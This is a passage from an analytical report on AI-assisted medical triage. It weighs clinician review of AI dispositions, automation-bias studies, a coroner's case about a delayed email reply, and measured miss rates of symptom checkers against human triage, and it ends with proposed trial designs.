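Early use also depends on suppliers' willingness to share information. A review of AI tools in the South East for NHS England (2025) asked suppliers for details, including safety assurance, and obtained information on 60% of the products it asked about. Some suppliers declined to take part, citing commercial sensitivity. HTN reports that 65% of respondents to research for a national commission on AI regulation wanted more done on post-market surveillance, which is manufacturers' duty to collect and act on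 safety data about their devices. A health service that wants to monitor a tool closely would do well to write access to the data into the contract.

### What would count against early use

The case for early use would be much weaker if researchers followed up abandoned calls and found few emergencies, or found that most of the callers had gone straight to A&E. The tool would then have to match the staff it replaced, because reaching more people would count for little in its favour. The same would be true if the app mainly attracted confident users who would have got through by phone anyway, while the people who gave up on calls mostly did not use apps.

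The Patchs study could also damage the case for early use. If urgent requests take just as long at practices with the AI feature as at those without it, the link between better digital access and faster emergency care will look doubtful. The comparison with chatbots would be weaker if evidence showed that patients follow mistaken advice to stay at home when it comes from an NHS tool but would have questioned the same advice from ChatGPT.

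The London stage will show whether early use comes with monitoring in practice. If that stage ends in mid-2027 with new figures for queues and satisfaction but none for missed emergencies, and the national rollout still goes ahead, NHS England will have used the tool early without collecting the evidence that was supposed to justify early use.

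## The case for a clinician in every routing decision

Some people would have software take the patient's history and propose a disposition, which a clinician would then accept or change. Martin could describe his chest symptoms at nine in the evening without waiting on the phone, and a nurse or doctor would read his answers before anyone concluded that he had indigestion.

Many services already have clinicians check the AI's work. Clinicians reviewed the summaries in the NHS App trial at Wealden Ridge. Companies that offer medical chatbots built on language models have mostly had licensed clinicians review the transcripts, according to *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026). In June 2026 the American Medical Association adopted policies to keep AI under physician oversight (Physicians Practice, 2026). Patients also seem to want clinician oversight.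 Alamoudi and colleagues cite research at 14 British practices which found that staff and patients would accept AI in online requests if clinicians oversaw it and replies came promptly.

A clinician can ring the patient to ask a question that the software missed, and may know that this patient never complains. Doctors routinely supervise nurse practitioners and physician assistants who see patients on their own, so there is a precedent for this in medicine. Software also seems to need less proof of safety before it is used if a clinician reviews every decision, because the clinician should catch its mistakes. Whether they do depends on what they read, when they read it and how readily they reject the software's decision.

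### Four kinds of review

In review before release, a clinician must approve the disposition before the patient is told it. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* with g-AMIE, a version of Google's AMIE that takes a history but withholds individual medical advice. g-AMIE drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient. A doctor can edit both, then send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. The doctor can catch anything g-AMIE missed that is recognisable from the transcript, but the patient has to wait for the review.

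In time-limited review, the patient gets the software's answer first and a clinician checks it soon afterwards. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, the telehealth company Alan's chatbot, which excludes high-risk conversations. A GP must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes, and can edit replies or take over the conversation. This can catch the same misses as review before release if somebody can still reach the patient, but Martin may have taken an antacid and gone to bed with his phone off.

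A service could instead review only low-urgency dispositions, such as pharmacy or home. Clinicians then concentrate on possible cases of severe under-triage, but they never see an emergency that the software has sent to a GP. Reviewing a random sample takes even less clinician time and can reveal a recurring fault, but it rarely catches an error in a particular patient's triage in time to correct it.

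The table applies each kind of review to the earlier hypothetical tool, which triaged 1,000 patients and missed five of the ten emergencies among them. It sent three of those five to a GP and the other two to a pharmacy or home.

| What clinicians review | Contacts read | Missed emergencies among them | When they read |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Everything, before release | 1,000 | 5 | Before the patient has the advice |
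| Everything, within a time limit | 1,000 | 5 | After the patient has the advice |
| Pharmacy and home dispositions | 577 | 2 | Before or after |
| A random 5% | 50 | 0.25 on average | Usually too late for that patient |

These are upper limits, because a reviewer can read about an emergency the software missed and still approve the software's decision. That is especially likely if the software never asked the important question. For the woman with a sudden headache, the reviewer would see a tidy summary of a headache since yesterday. A careful reviewer might notice that it omits how the pain began and ring her, but that takes much longer than reading the summary.

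### Whether clinicians correct wrong advice

Vedadi and colleagues came closest to testing review at first contact. Actors played patients in 60 written scenarios, and experienced primary care doctors reviewed the resulting notes without knowing whether g-AMIE or a human clinician had taken the history. The reviewers accepted g-AMIE's message to the patient, sometimes after editing it, in 93.3% of scenarios. Independent doctors judged the reviewers' decisions appropriate in only 50%, and mostly faulted the editing. They rated g-AMIE's diagnoses as better after the reviewers' edits in about 4 of the 60 scenarios and worse in 13.

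The reviewers were still useful. They often added urgent tests or moved the patient to a higher level of care, and consistently corrected details the software had made up. The researchers suspect that reviewers and judges partly disagreed about what makes a good note. The study used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google has long since surpassed, so it is a better guide to how doctors review than to how well current software takes a history.

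*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment that provides the clearest numbers on how often people follow bad advice. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced readers rated only 19.8% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 79.7% when it was right. Very experienced readers did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A triage reviewer might see hundreds of sound dispositions before a dangerous one, which could build more trust than ten correct suggestions did. But a reviewer would soon stop trusting a tool that was wrong as often as this one.

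More recent experiments also found harm from wrong advice. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), 259 US clinicians made treatment decisions about patients with acute respiratory failure. Inaccurate AI predictions made them less accurate than they were without AI, and they overtreated and undertreated more patients. Withholding the inaccurate predictions partly restored their accuracy, but they undertreated more of the patients who needed help than they did without AI. This increase in undertreatment occurred only among clinicians who had never used AI in practice. A triage tool that leaves the urgency blank when it is unsure could cause the same problem if reviewers take the blank to mean "not urgent".

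*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports milder effects. AI generally improved people's performance in assessing pathology images, and the rate of errors they would probably not have made without it was about 7%. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, though there may have been too few to tell. It did seem to make their consequences worse.

Clinicians defer to people as well as to machines. In an earlier experiment summarised in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), wrong advice reduced accuracy whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human. A doctor who checks a nurse's triage decisions may have the same weakness, so deference alone is no reason to prefer nurse triage over AI triage.

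Reviewers can also fail to benefit from good advice. In a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, those who could use a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those who could not scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports a more encouraging trial, in which physicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. But they did not clearly beat the AI alone.

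The obvious remedies have a mixed record. *AI Consilium* also cites a randomised study in which biased AI advice reduced clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests making users think slowly and deliberately, which is hard to do with a long queue. In a trial with medical students, a similar technique did not reduce diagnostic errors, according to *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026). Having reviewers record their own disposition before seeing the software's would probably protect their judgement best, but they would then be doing the triage themselves.

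Everyday use differs from all these experiments. *Designing for situated AI-human decision making* (Wilson, Scott and colleagues, 2024) studied rule-based software in British general practice that suggested which team should see a patient, in what way and how urgently. Staff could approve all three suggestions with one click. Some practices gave this job to doctors and others to administrative staff with clinical support, so the person checking the suggestions was not always a clinician. The evaluators saw possible time savings but no evidence that accuracy had changed, and they had no definitive record of the right answers to check against. They also found that replacing eight time-based urgency labels with three descriptive ones changed the urgency staff assigned to requests, without any influence from the algorithm. Results from one screen design may therefore not hold for another.

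None of these studies measured how often reviewers correct a disposition that is too low for a real patient. The planted errors concerned images and hospital treatment, where the reviewer already had the evidence. In triage, the reviewer may have to phone the patient to get it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that clinicians tend to defer more when advice is harder to check.

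### The death of Allan Robin Hamilton

On 14 November 2023 Allan Robin Hamilton emailed his GP practice in Greater Manchester to say he was having breathing difficulties and wanted advice. The practice replied on 17 November, asking whether he still needed an appointment. Two days later he was found unresponsive at home. He had died of lobar pneumonia. The senior coroner concluded in *Allan Hamilton Prevention of Future Deaths Report* (Mutch, 2024) that he would probably not have died when he did if he had seen a doctor on the day he emailed.

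No AI was involved, as far as the coroner's report and the official replies show. The message sat in an ordinary inbox. Mutch found that the practice had no system for tracking such emails and no clear one for triaging them. She warned that electronic contact works only if practices check regularly for messages, keep a clear audit trail and have medically qualified staff do the triage.

The Pike Practice disputes part of this account. Its *SSP Response to Regulation 28* (2024) says that it never encouraged patients to email about medical problems and had separate online systems for triage. Staff normally read emails within 48 hours but took a day longer over this one. Even 48 hours is a long time to leave someone struggling to breathe. The automatic reply at the time gave a phone number and pointed to an online form, but did not mention 999. The practice has since added an instruction to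 ring 999 for shortness of breath or chest pain, and now audits its response times every month.

Martin's case illustrates the risk of delay when review is required before release. A doctor who would have recognised the danger immediately could not help while the email was unread, and an AI-written summary can wait just as long in a review queue. The Department of Health and Social Care (2024) replied that GPs' contracts require an appropriate response on the day of contact, or the next day if the patient writes in the afternoon. A response within that time could still have been too late for Martin.

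Software with a simple check for "breathing difficulties" could have instructed Hamilton within seconds to ring 999, and alerted staff. A service that has clinicians review dispositions should therefore let the software send emergency instructions immediately and hold only the less urgent ones for review. Strictly speaking, this abandons the principle of a clinician in every routing decision, but only where waiting is most dangerous. England's 111 website already issues such instructions automatically.

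### Reviewing 1,000 contacts a day

If a service receives 1,000 contacts a day and a clinician spends two minutes on each, review takes about 33 clinician hours a day. With each reviewer reading for six hours per shift, the service needs six reviewers every day.

Clinicians would need 19 hours to read only the invented tool's pharmacy and home dispositions, but they would not see the three emergencies sent to a GP. Reading the GP dispositions as well would raise the total to 32 hours and give them a chance to catch all five missed emergencies. Leaving out the emergency dispositions would save barely an hour, so the main reason to leave them out is to avoid delaying those patients.

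A review may also take longer than two minutes. Reviewing g-AMIE's work took doctors about 60% as long as a full consultation by text. *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications* reports that Chinese emergency nurses take three to five minutes to triage a patient. At that pace, nurses could triage all 1,000 patients themselves in 50 to 83 hours. The comparison is rough because emergency nurses see their patients in person, but if a proper review takes four minutes instead of two, much or all of the saving disappears.

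The work is also monotonous. A reviewer would read 180 contacts in a six-hour shift and find, on average, just under one missed emergency. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which draws on 350,000 conversations with an AI coach, warns that reviewing every message is impractical and leads to mistakes as reviewers tire. It also warns that occasional, unplanned review is likely to miss important failures.

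When reviewers cannot keep up, either the queue grows or the service limits requests. Wilson and colleagues found practices that closed their online portals after a short period or a set number of requests. Patients who came later had to phone instead, so requiring review without enough reviewers can recreate the access problem that AI triage is supposed to solve.

### Who answers for a missed emergency

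Vedadi and colleagues leave accountability with the doctor who approves the message. Many US healthcare providers want the companies that make AI devices to bear more of it. In August 2026 the US medical device regulator, the FDA (2026), published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. MedTech Dive reported that hospitals and medical groups had already told the FDA, in response to an earlier request, that monitoring AI devices was the manufacturers' job.

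The AMA wants physicians to oversee AI, but it also wants to limit their liability for AI errors. Limiting liability is reasonable when the reviewer could not have seen the error. In one scenario, g-AMIE overlooked a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A doctor who read only the note would have had no reason to object. Limiting liability is less reasonable if the alarming symptom was on the reviewer's screen and the reviewer approved the disposition anyway, although an employer who allowed two minutes per patient still shares the blame.

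In its reply to Mutch, the government put responsibility for managing patients' messages in England on practices, as independent businesses. A practice that relies on a supplier's triage software would need the supplier's test results and error reports to meet that responsibility, and may not have the staff to interpret them.

Reviewers could also make a product look safer to regulators than it is. The FDA's paper proposes to judge risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports this approach but wants refinements. Under this approach, a company could make its tool count as less independent by adding a clinician who approves nearly everything. Regulators should treat a reviewer as lowering risk only if the company can show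 that its reviewers change wrong dispositions.

### What would settle whether review adds safety

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* argues that a second reader improves safety only if the clinician and the model do not fail on the same cases for the same reasons. A triage service also needs to know how often reviewers change a correct disposition to a wrong one.

Let *m* be the software's missed-emergency rate, *c* the share of those misses that reviewers correct, and *d* the share of correctly identified emergencies that reviewers wrongly downgrade. The missed-emergency rate after review is *m*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *m*)*d*. Review therefore helps only if *mc* is greater than (1 − *m*)*d*. These figures are invented:

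| Software misses (*m*) | Reviewers correct (*c*) | Reviewers downgrade (*d*) | Missed after review |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 50% | 2% | 11.6% |
| 20% | 10% | 2% | 19.6% |
| 2% | 50% | 2% | 3.0% |

When the software is poor and the reviewers are alert, review removes almost half of the missed emergencies. If the reviewers nearly always agree with the software, review removes almost none. When the software is good, the same alert reviewers increase the number of missed emergencies, because they downgrade more emergencies than they catch. A service could largely prevent this by requiring reviewers to speak to the patient before downgrading an emergency, but more of the software's needless referrals would then go uncorrected.

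Health services could measure *c* and *d* without endangering anyone. They could insert simulated patients with known wrong dispositions into the ordinary review queue, keep the workload normal, and count how many the reviewers correct. They could also have other clinicians triage a set of real contacts without seeing the software's answer, to learn whether people and software miss the same emergencies. The case for review would be strong if reviewers at full workload corrected most of the planted misses and rarely downgraded a real emergency. If they approved most of the misses, review would mainly shift blame for the software's errors onto the reviewer.

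Even a good result would not show whether reading every contact is the best use of the time. Clinicians could spend the same 33 hours making about 200 ten-minute phone calls to the patients whose answers leave the most doubt. A trial that randomised contacts to full review or targeted calls, then checked the patients' hospital records, would show which approach misses fewer emergencies.

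## How often symptom checkers and human triage miss emergencies

In the example that supported early use, call handlers missed 15% of emergencies and a new tool missed 20%. Both numbers were invented. Most measured rates are higher, for both staff and software. The two are hard to compare because hardly any studies have tested them on the same patients.

### Symptom checkers from 2015 to 2025

In the first large audit, published in the BMJ in 2015, Semigran and colleagues entered 45 vignettes into 23 symptom checkers, 15 of which gave triage advice. The vignettes were split equally between emergencies, cases that needed ordinary medical care and cases that needed only self-care. The advice was right 57% of the time, according to *Triage and Diagnostic Accuracy of Online Symptom Checkers* (Riboli-Sasco, El-Osta and colleagues, 2023). For emergencies it was right 80% of the time, so the average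 tool missed one in five.

In *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* (2022), Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues repeated the audit in 2020 with the same vignettes and 22 apps. Median accuracy changed little, from 59% to 56%, but the apps handled emergencies differently. The table covers the apps that could give all three kinds of advice.

| Advice given for the emergency vignettes | 2015 (11 apps) | 2020 (17 apps) |
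|---|---:|---:|
| Emergency care | 79% | 57% |
| Non-emergency care | 17% | 40% |
| Self-care | 4% | 3% |

The newer apps missed 43% of emergencies, up from 21%. Severe under-triage did not increase, because the apps directed all the additional missed emergencies to non-emergency care rather than self-care. The higher miss rate came with fewer false alarms, as the share of self-care vignettes that received emergency advice fell from 18% to 3%.

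Whether that trade-off was good depends on how much worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary trip. The next table applies the median results to 1,000 patients, 10 of whom have emergencies, with one missed emergency again counted as being as bad as 99 unnecessary trips. It also includes the median layperson's results, from a survey that used the same vignettes.

| Who decides | Emergencies missed | Unnecessary trips | Total harm |
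|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Median app, 2015 | 1.4 | 177 | 319 |
| Median layperson | 2.7 | 99 | 363 |
| Median app, 2020 | 4.8 | 66 | 543 |

On these weights the older apps did the least harm and the newer ones did more than people deciding for themselves. The older apps stay ahead of the newer ones as long as a missed emergency is worse than about 33 unnecessary trips. (The calculation is rough. The median for catching emergencies and the median for avoiding false alarms may come from different apps, and real patients are less clear-cut than vignettes.)

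Apps getting worse may not explain all of the change. Only 8 of the 15 triage tools from 2015 were still available. Schmieding and colleagues also scored a few apps more strictly. When an app gave different advice for each possible diagnosis, they used the advice for the first diagnosis, while Semigran and colleagues had used the most urgent advice. But a separate 2020 Australian audit by Hill and colleagues found much the same pattern, with the median tool catching about 62% of emergencies.

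In the 2020 audit, apps put the right diagnosis first in 234 cases but still gave the wrong triage advice in 88 of them. The advice was too cautious in about half of those 88 cases and not cautious enough in the rest. A tool could therefore list a heart attack first among Martin's possible diagnoses and still tell him to see his GP.

Wallace, Chan and colleagues (2022) reviewed 10 studies of 48 symptom checkers in *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools* and found average triage accuracy between 49% and 90%. Accuracy for emergencies was lowest in a test of eye conditions, where the WebMD checker correctly triaged 39% of emergencies and 88% of non-urgent cases. Wallace and colleagues concluded that relying on such tools could be a significant hazard, and asked for large studies showing that they are no worse than current practice. A year later, Riboli-Sasco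 and colleagues reviewed 14 studies and judged that the tools could not yet replace triage by phone or in person.

Neither review included a comparison with how well patients triage themselves. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) added that comparison and the first studies of language models. They found 19 studies.

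| Who decides | Overall accuracy | Average share of emergencies missed (range) | Self-care cases judged correctly |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Symptom checkers | 11.5–90.0% | 25.5% (0–43%) | 42% |
| Language models | 57.8–76.0% | 33.3% (13–50%) | 11% |
| Laypeople | 47.3–62.4% | 32.1% (21–43%) | 36% |

The language models in this review were GPT-4 and its contemporaries, so that row is out of date, but the other two are still relevant. Laypeople missed about a third of emergencies, only slightly more than the symptom checkers, and did worse at recognising when they could safely stay at home. Kopka and colleagues infer that people need more help deciding whether to seek care at all than deciding whether something is an emergency. That is reasonable for the average person, but it does little for those whose emergencies go unrecognised. The averages also come from different studies with different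 vignettes, so the gap of seven percentage points between symptom checkers and laypeople could easily be due to differences in the cases each group saw.

### Why the ranges are so wide

The accuracy range of 11.5% to 90% partly reflects differences in how good the tools are. On the same vignettes in 2015, the best tool was right 78% of the time and the worst 33%. But accuracy also depends on how many of the cases are emergencies, and a tool with low accuracy doesn't necessarily miss them. The worst tool, iTriage, advised emergency care for every vignette, so it missed no emergencies. It scored 33% because a third of the vignettes were emergencies. If 40 of the 45 vignettes had been emergencies, the same useless tool would have scored 89%.

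Scoring rules affect results at least as much. Gilbert and colleagues tested a set of apps on 200 vignettes in 2020. Riboli-Sasco and colleagues list the app Symptomate as the best in that study, at 97.8%, but Kopka and colleagues, drawing on the same study, give it the lowest score in their review, 11.5%. The higher figure appears to be the share of advice that was safe, including overly cautious advice, while the lower one appears to count only exact matches on a six-level urgency scale. Both figures can be correct, so a company could quote either.

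The results also depend on the reference standard. In one study, 14 GPs supplied three different sets of consensus answers to the same 50 vignettes, and the app scored 85%, 92% or 88% depending on which set the researchers used. Another study counted everyone who had come to an emergency department as an emergency, so an app that correctly told someone to see a GP would have been marked wrong. In the largest study that Riboli-Sasco and colleagues found, of 25,333 British patients, the software matched the triage nurse only 30.7% of the time. That figure doesn't show who was right, and a study that treats the nurse's decision as correct cannot show that the software is better than the nurse.

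The results may also depend on who enters the symptoms and who runs the study. In most studies, one person entered all the cases. Researchers in a Hong Kong study replaced complaints that the apps did not cover with ones that they did, which probably improved the apps' results. A study of the Ada app had five authors, four of whom worked for Ada. Kopka and colleagues rated 17 of the 19 studies they reviewed as having a high or unclear risk of bias in at least one respect, and only five used cases from real patients.

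Missed-emergency rates avoid some of these problems because they aren't affected by how many easy cases the researchers included. But they vary with how hard the emergencies were, and they are calculated from very few cases. With 15 emergency vignettes, each extra miss raises an app's rate by almost seven percentage points.

### A trial with 2,543 hospital patients

The largest prospective safety study of a symptom checker had much more favourable results. In *A Symptom-Checker for Adult Patients Visiting an Interdisciplinary Emergency Care Center*, Meer and colleagues (2024) asked 2,543 adults at a hospital in Baden, Switzerland, to describe their symptoms to a program called SMASS on a tablet. Staff then treated them as usual. No case met the trial's main definition of potentially hazardous under-triage, and the program over-triaged 17.7% of patients.

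The definition deserves a close look, because a case had to pass three panels of doctors to count:

1. One doctor from the first panel read the report that SMASS had produced and chose a range of acceptable dispositions. SMASS's advice fell below that range for 210 patients (8.3%).
2. Two more doctors examined those 210 cases. Both agreed that the advice was too low for 50 of them.
3. Five further doctors read the reports on those 50 patients along with their hospital discharge reports, and each rated how likely it was that the advice had put the patient's life or health at risk. A case counted only if all five chose "rather likely" or "likely".

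The five doctors never all agreed that a triage decision was dangerous. A majority agreed in four cases, but majority agreement was a looser criterion that the researchers added to their original plan. In one of the four cases, three doctors thought danger was rather likely or likely and two thought it was rather unlikely. Four is still the better figure to remember, because most people would want to know about a triage decision that three out of five experts considered dangerous.

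Using several doctors made sense because triage has no single right answer, and one cautious doctor could have rejected sensible advice. But the panels could only remove cases from the count. If the first doctor wrongly accepted a disposition, nobody looked at it again.

A more serious problem is that the first two panels judged SMASS from its own reports. If SMASS had failed to ask the woman with the sudden headache how the pain began, the first doctor would probably have accepted routine care. Her case would then never have reached the panel that could see the bleed in her discharge report. The trial was therefore weakest at finding the failure that most worries people who want proof first.

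The trial's result, four misses in 2,543 patients (0.16%), is also a share of all patients, not of emergencies. Four misses would be 4% of emergencies if 100 patients had dangerous conditions, and 20% if 20 did. The trial does not report how many did, so readers cannot calculate the missed-emergency rate. It also excluded patients who needed immediate life-saving treatment, people who could not use a tablet or speak one of four languages, and people whose complaints SMASS did not cover.

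Meer is the founder and chief executive of the company that makes SMASS. But an independent statistician analysed the data, a university trial unit monitored the study, and 11 of the 12 panel doctors had no tie to the company. The trial is good evidence that SMASS rarely gave obviously dangerous advice to people who had already decided to go to hospital. It does not show whether SMASS would have sent the right people there from home.

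### How often people miss emergencies

A GP receptionist is often the first person a patient speaks to. In *Receptionist rECognition and rEferral of Patients with Stroke (RECEPTS)* (Mellor, Sheppard and colleagues, 2015), actors made 520 unannounced calls to 52 practices around Birmingham and described stroke symptoms. Receptionists told the caller to ring for an ambulance, or put them straight through to a GP, in 69% of calls. The other 31% count as misses, including calls in which the receptionist told the caller to make their own way to A&E.

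The receptionists' responses depended heavily on how the actor described the stroke. They were good at recognising a drooping face, a weak arm and slurred speech together, and far less likely to act on vomiting and double vision. When a caller with those less familiar symptoms also said "stroke", 93% of the calls led to an immediate response. Receptionists may do worse in practice. Half of the ten scripts included at least two of the three classic signs, but only 3% of real stroke patients who ring for an ambulance mention more than one symptom. The actors also avoided the busiest hours, and the receptionists knew that some kind of study was under way. Only 14% of those who answered a questionnaire had been trained to recognise stroke.

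Callers to England's 111 line usually speak first to an adviser with no clinical qualification, who works through the NHS Pathways questions. Marincowitz, Stone and colleagues (2022) linked calls from 40,261 adults in Yorkshire in spring 2020 to hospital and death records, in *Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19*. Within 30 days, 1,200 of the callers had died or needed organ support. The service had advised 310 of those 1,200 (26%) to look after themselves or wait for a non-urgent assessment.

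The 26% figure is only a rough estimate of the missed-emergency rate. It may be too high because some callers may have been well enough to stay at home when they rang and deteriorated later. Only about a quarter of the deaths and organ failures came within three days. It may also be too low because the researchers counted any clinical assessment within four hours as a success. If they had counted only an ambulance, the service would have missed 62%. Using each caller's last contact before the outcome, instead of the first, reduced the 26% figure only to about 23%.

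Among patients who became seriously ill, those who had contacted the service three or more times had four times the odds of having received advice that was not urgent enough. Marincowitz and colleagues passed this finding to the service so that it could treat repeat contact as a warning sign. An AI triage tool could easily apply the same rule if it had access to records of a patient's earlier contacts.

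Ambulance call handlers missed far fewer of the seriously ill. *Accuracy of emergency medical service telephone triage*, a study of 12,653 emergency patients with suspected COVID-19, used the same outcome and found that the service sent no ambulance to 5% of those who died or needed organ support. The service achieved this by sending ambulances to 84% of all the patients. Call handlers do less well when they have to recognise a specific condition. In the studies collected in *The accuracy of medical dispatch*, they recognised 53% to 86% of strokes and 66% to 93% of cardiac arrests.

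Clinical training helps less than one might expect. *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage* (Graversen, Christensen and colleagues, 2020) reports a study in which 24 doctors assessed recordings of 1,294 out-of-hours calls in Denmark without being told who had answered them.

| Who answered | Under-triage | Over-triage | Average call |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nurses with decision software | 3.7% | 9.1% | 4 min 44 s |
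| GPs | 7.3% | 4.3% | 2 min 57 s |
| Other doctors | 6.1% | 8.2% | 4 min 1 s |

The nurses under-triaged half as many callers as the GPs. They also took two minutes longer, asked more of the essential questions and sent more people to a higher level of care than necessary. The two groups worked in different regions under different systems, so the software, the longer calls or local habits could explain the gap as well as the profession could. Only one doctor assessed each call, and the assessors rated members of their own group slightly more favourably, though the researchers adjusted for this. These percentages are shares of all calls, so they can't be compared with the 26% or 31% above, which are shares of people who were seriously ill or described a stroke.

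In the Dutch study *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling*, simulated patients phoned 17 out-of-hours centres without being detected. Call handlers asked, on average, only 21% of the questions the researchers considered obligatory, and underestimated the urgency in 41% of calls. None of the cases was highly urgent, though, and staff are known to handle highly urgent calls better.

Emergency department nurses see patients in person and still miss many serious cases. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.3 million visits to 21 Californian hospitals. The index runs from level 1, for patients who need life-saving treatment at once, to level 5. Sax and colleagues judged the nurses' ratings by the care patients later received. For example, they counted a visit as under-triaged if the nurse had assigned level 3 and the patient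 then received a critical drug or a breathing tube.

By that measure, nurses under-triaged only 3.3% of all visits, but they assigned level 3, 4 or 5 to 34% of the patients who needed critical treatment. The first figure is low because critical illness is rare even in an emergency department. Among the very sickest patients, 14% were assigned one of these less urgent levels. The errors included strokes at level 4 and septic shock at level 3. Black patients were 18.5% more likely to be under-triaged than white patients, after adjustment for other differences.

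This method too can count a correct assessment as under-triage, because some patients get worse after the nurse has assessed them. Concentrated glucose accounted for nearly half of the under-triage that involved one important group of drugs. It is often given to diabetic patients, whose blood sugar may have fallen while they waited. The hospitals were also using a version of the index that has since been replaced.

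### Which comparisons are fair

Put side by side, the rates look surprisingly similar.

| Who decides | Cases | What counts as an emergency | Missed |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Symptom checkers, 2015 | Vignettes | Label on the vignette | 21% |
| Symptom checkers, 2020 | Vignettes | Label on the vignette | 43% |
| Laypeople | Mostly vignettes | Researchers' or doctors' judgement | 32% |
| GP receptionists | Actors on the phone | Any stroke symptoms | 31% |
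| 111 call advisers | Real callers | Death or organ support within 30 days | 26% |
| Emergency nurses | Real hospital patients | Critical treatment | 34% |

Each row of the table defines an emergency differently, and the people in some rows had a much easier task than those in others. The table therefore doesn't support the conclusion that everyone misses about 30% of emergencies and that software may as well take over. But it does show that human triage shouldn't be treated as a safe standard that software only has to approach.

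A fair comparison for AI triage is with whoever would otherwise have made the decision about the same patient. For Martin, that is a 111 adviser or Martin himself at nine in the evening, and possibly the receptionist at his GP surgery on a weekday morning. It is never an emergency department nurse, because he would see one only after going to the department.

Patients who reach a hospital differ from patients at home because they, or somebody near them, have already decided that the problem is serious. A man who mistakes his heart attack for indigestion and stays at home will not be included in a waiting-room study, although he is exactly the patient a triage app has to catch. In the two COVID-19 studies, outcomes differed greatly by route into care: 11.1% of patients who came through the ambulance service died or needed organ support, compared with 3% of 111 callers. A hospital nurse can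 also take a pulse and notice that a patient is grey, and a patient who collapses in the waiting room is more likely to be seen than one who collapses at home.

Some studies give laypeople and symptom checkers the same written vignettes, so differences between patients can't explain differences in accuracy. In *Benchmarking Triage Capability of Symptom Checkers Against That of Medical Laypersons*, 91 American adults assessed 60.9% of the vignettes correctly, and 15 symptom checkers assessed 58% correctly. The symptom checkers did better on emergencies than on the vignettes overall, recognising 80.6% of them. Vignettes are a fair test of judgement once the facts are known, but they don't test how well people or software gather those facts. Judging a stranger's chest pain on a screen is also different from judging one's own.

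Riboli-Sasco and colleagues describe a Canadian study in which 581 patients in emergency departments and family practices used an app. Doctors judged that the app's advice was right for 73% of patients, and that the patients' own decisions would have been right for 58%. Following the app could have cut hospital visits by 55%, but might have harmed 2–3% of patients by delaying their care. The study included only people who had already sought care.

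The human comparators also used software, as both the 111 advisers and the Danish nurses followed computer prompts. Since the 111 website uses the same question system as the phone line, comparing the two would show what the adviser adds. For example, a good adviser may hear that a caller is too breathless to finish a sentence. But in *A registry-based observational study comparing emergency calls assessed by emergency medical dispatchers*, under-triage was more common when a nurse supported the dispatcher than when the dispatcher worked alone, perhaps because the nurses took the more ambiguous calls.

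Patients may also ignore advice from software or people. Among callers whom the 111 phone service advised to look after themselves or see a GP, about 11% went to an emergency department anyway. Kopka and colleagues cite an experiment in which people made better decisions with a good symptom checker and corrected some of its mistakes, but were still less accurate than the tool. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* argues that accurate advice is not enough if it does not improve users' decisions. A comparison should therefore count where patients went as well as the advice they received.

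These miss rates affect the example behind early use, in which 700 of 1,000 people with emergencies got through by phone and half of the other 300 never sought urgent care. If call handlers miss 26% instead of 15%, the phone-only arrangement would miss 332 emergencies, while AI-first triage with a tool that misses 20% would miss 200. But if the tool misses 43%, like the apps of 2020, it would miss 430. The measured rates vary so widely that AI-first triage could look like a large improvement or a serious mistake.

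### A trial that would settle the comparison

Wallace and colleagues asked for evidence that symptom checkers are no worse than current practice, and Kopka and colleagues proposed randomised field experiments comparing them with telephone hotlines.

A health service would randomise people when they first seek help, before anyone knows how ill they are. Half would go to the AI tool and half to the current service, such as a 111 adviser or a receptionist. The analysis would include everyone, even people who hang up, abandon the app halfway or ignore the advice. Leaving them out would hide the main benefit that supporters claim for the tool and one of its most likely harms.

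Researchers would then link every patient to hospital and death records, as Marincowitz and colleagues did for 40,261 callers. Counting emergencies within three days would exclude most later illness, and a 30-day count would catch slower harm. Doctors blinded to each patient's group would use the hospital records to judge whether the patient had needed emergency care at first contact. They would need to check patients the tool had sent home as carefully as those it had flagged, without relying on the tool's summary of the interview. Researchers would also need to phone a random sample of patients with no later hospital record, since some would have gone to a private clinic or been harmed without seeking care.

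The trial would mainly measure the share of patients with emergencies who did not reach emergency care promptly and the share of other patients who went to an emergency department needlessly. Emergencies are rare at first contact, so the trial would have to be large.

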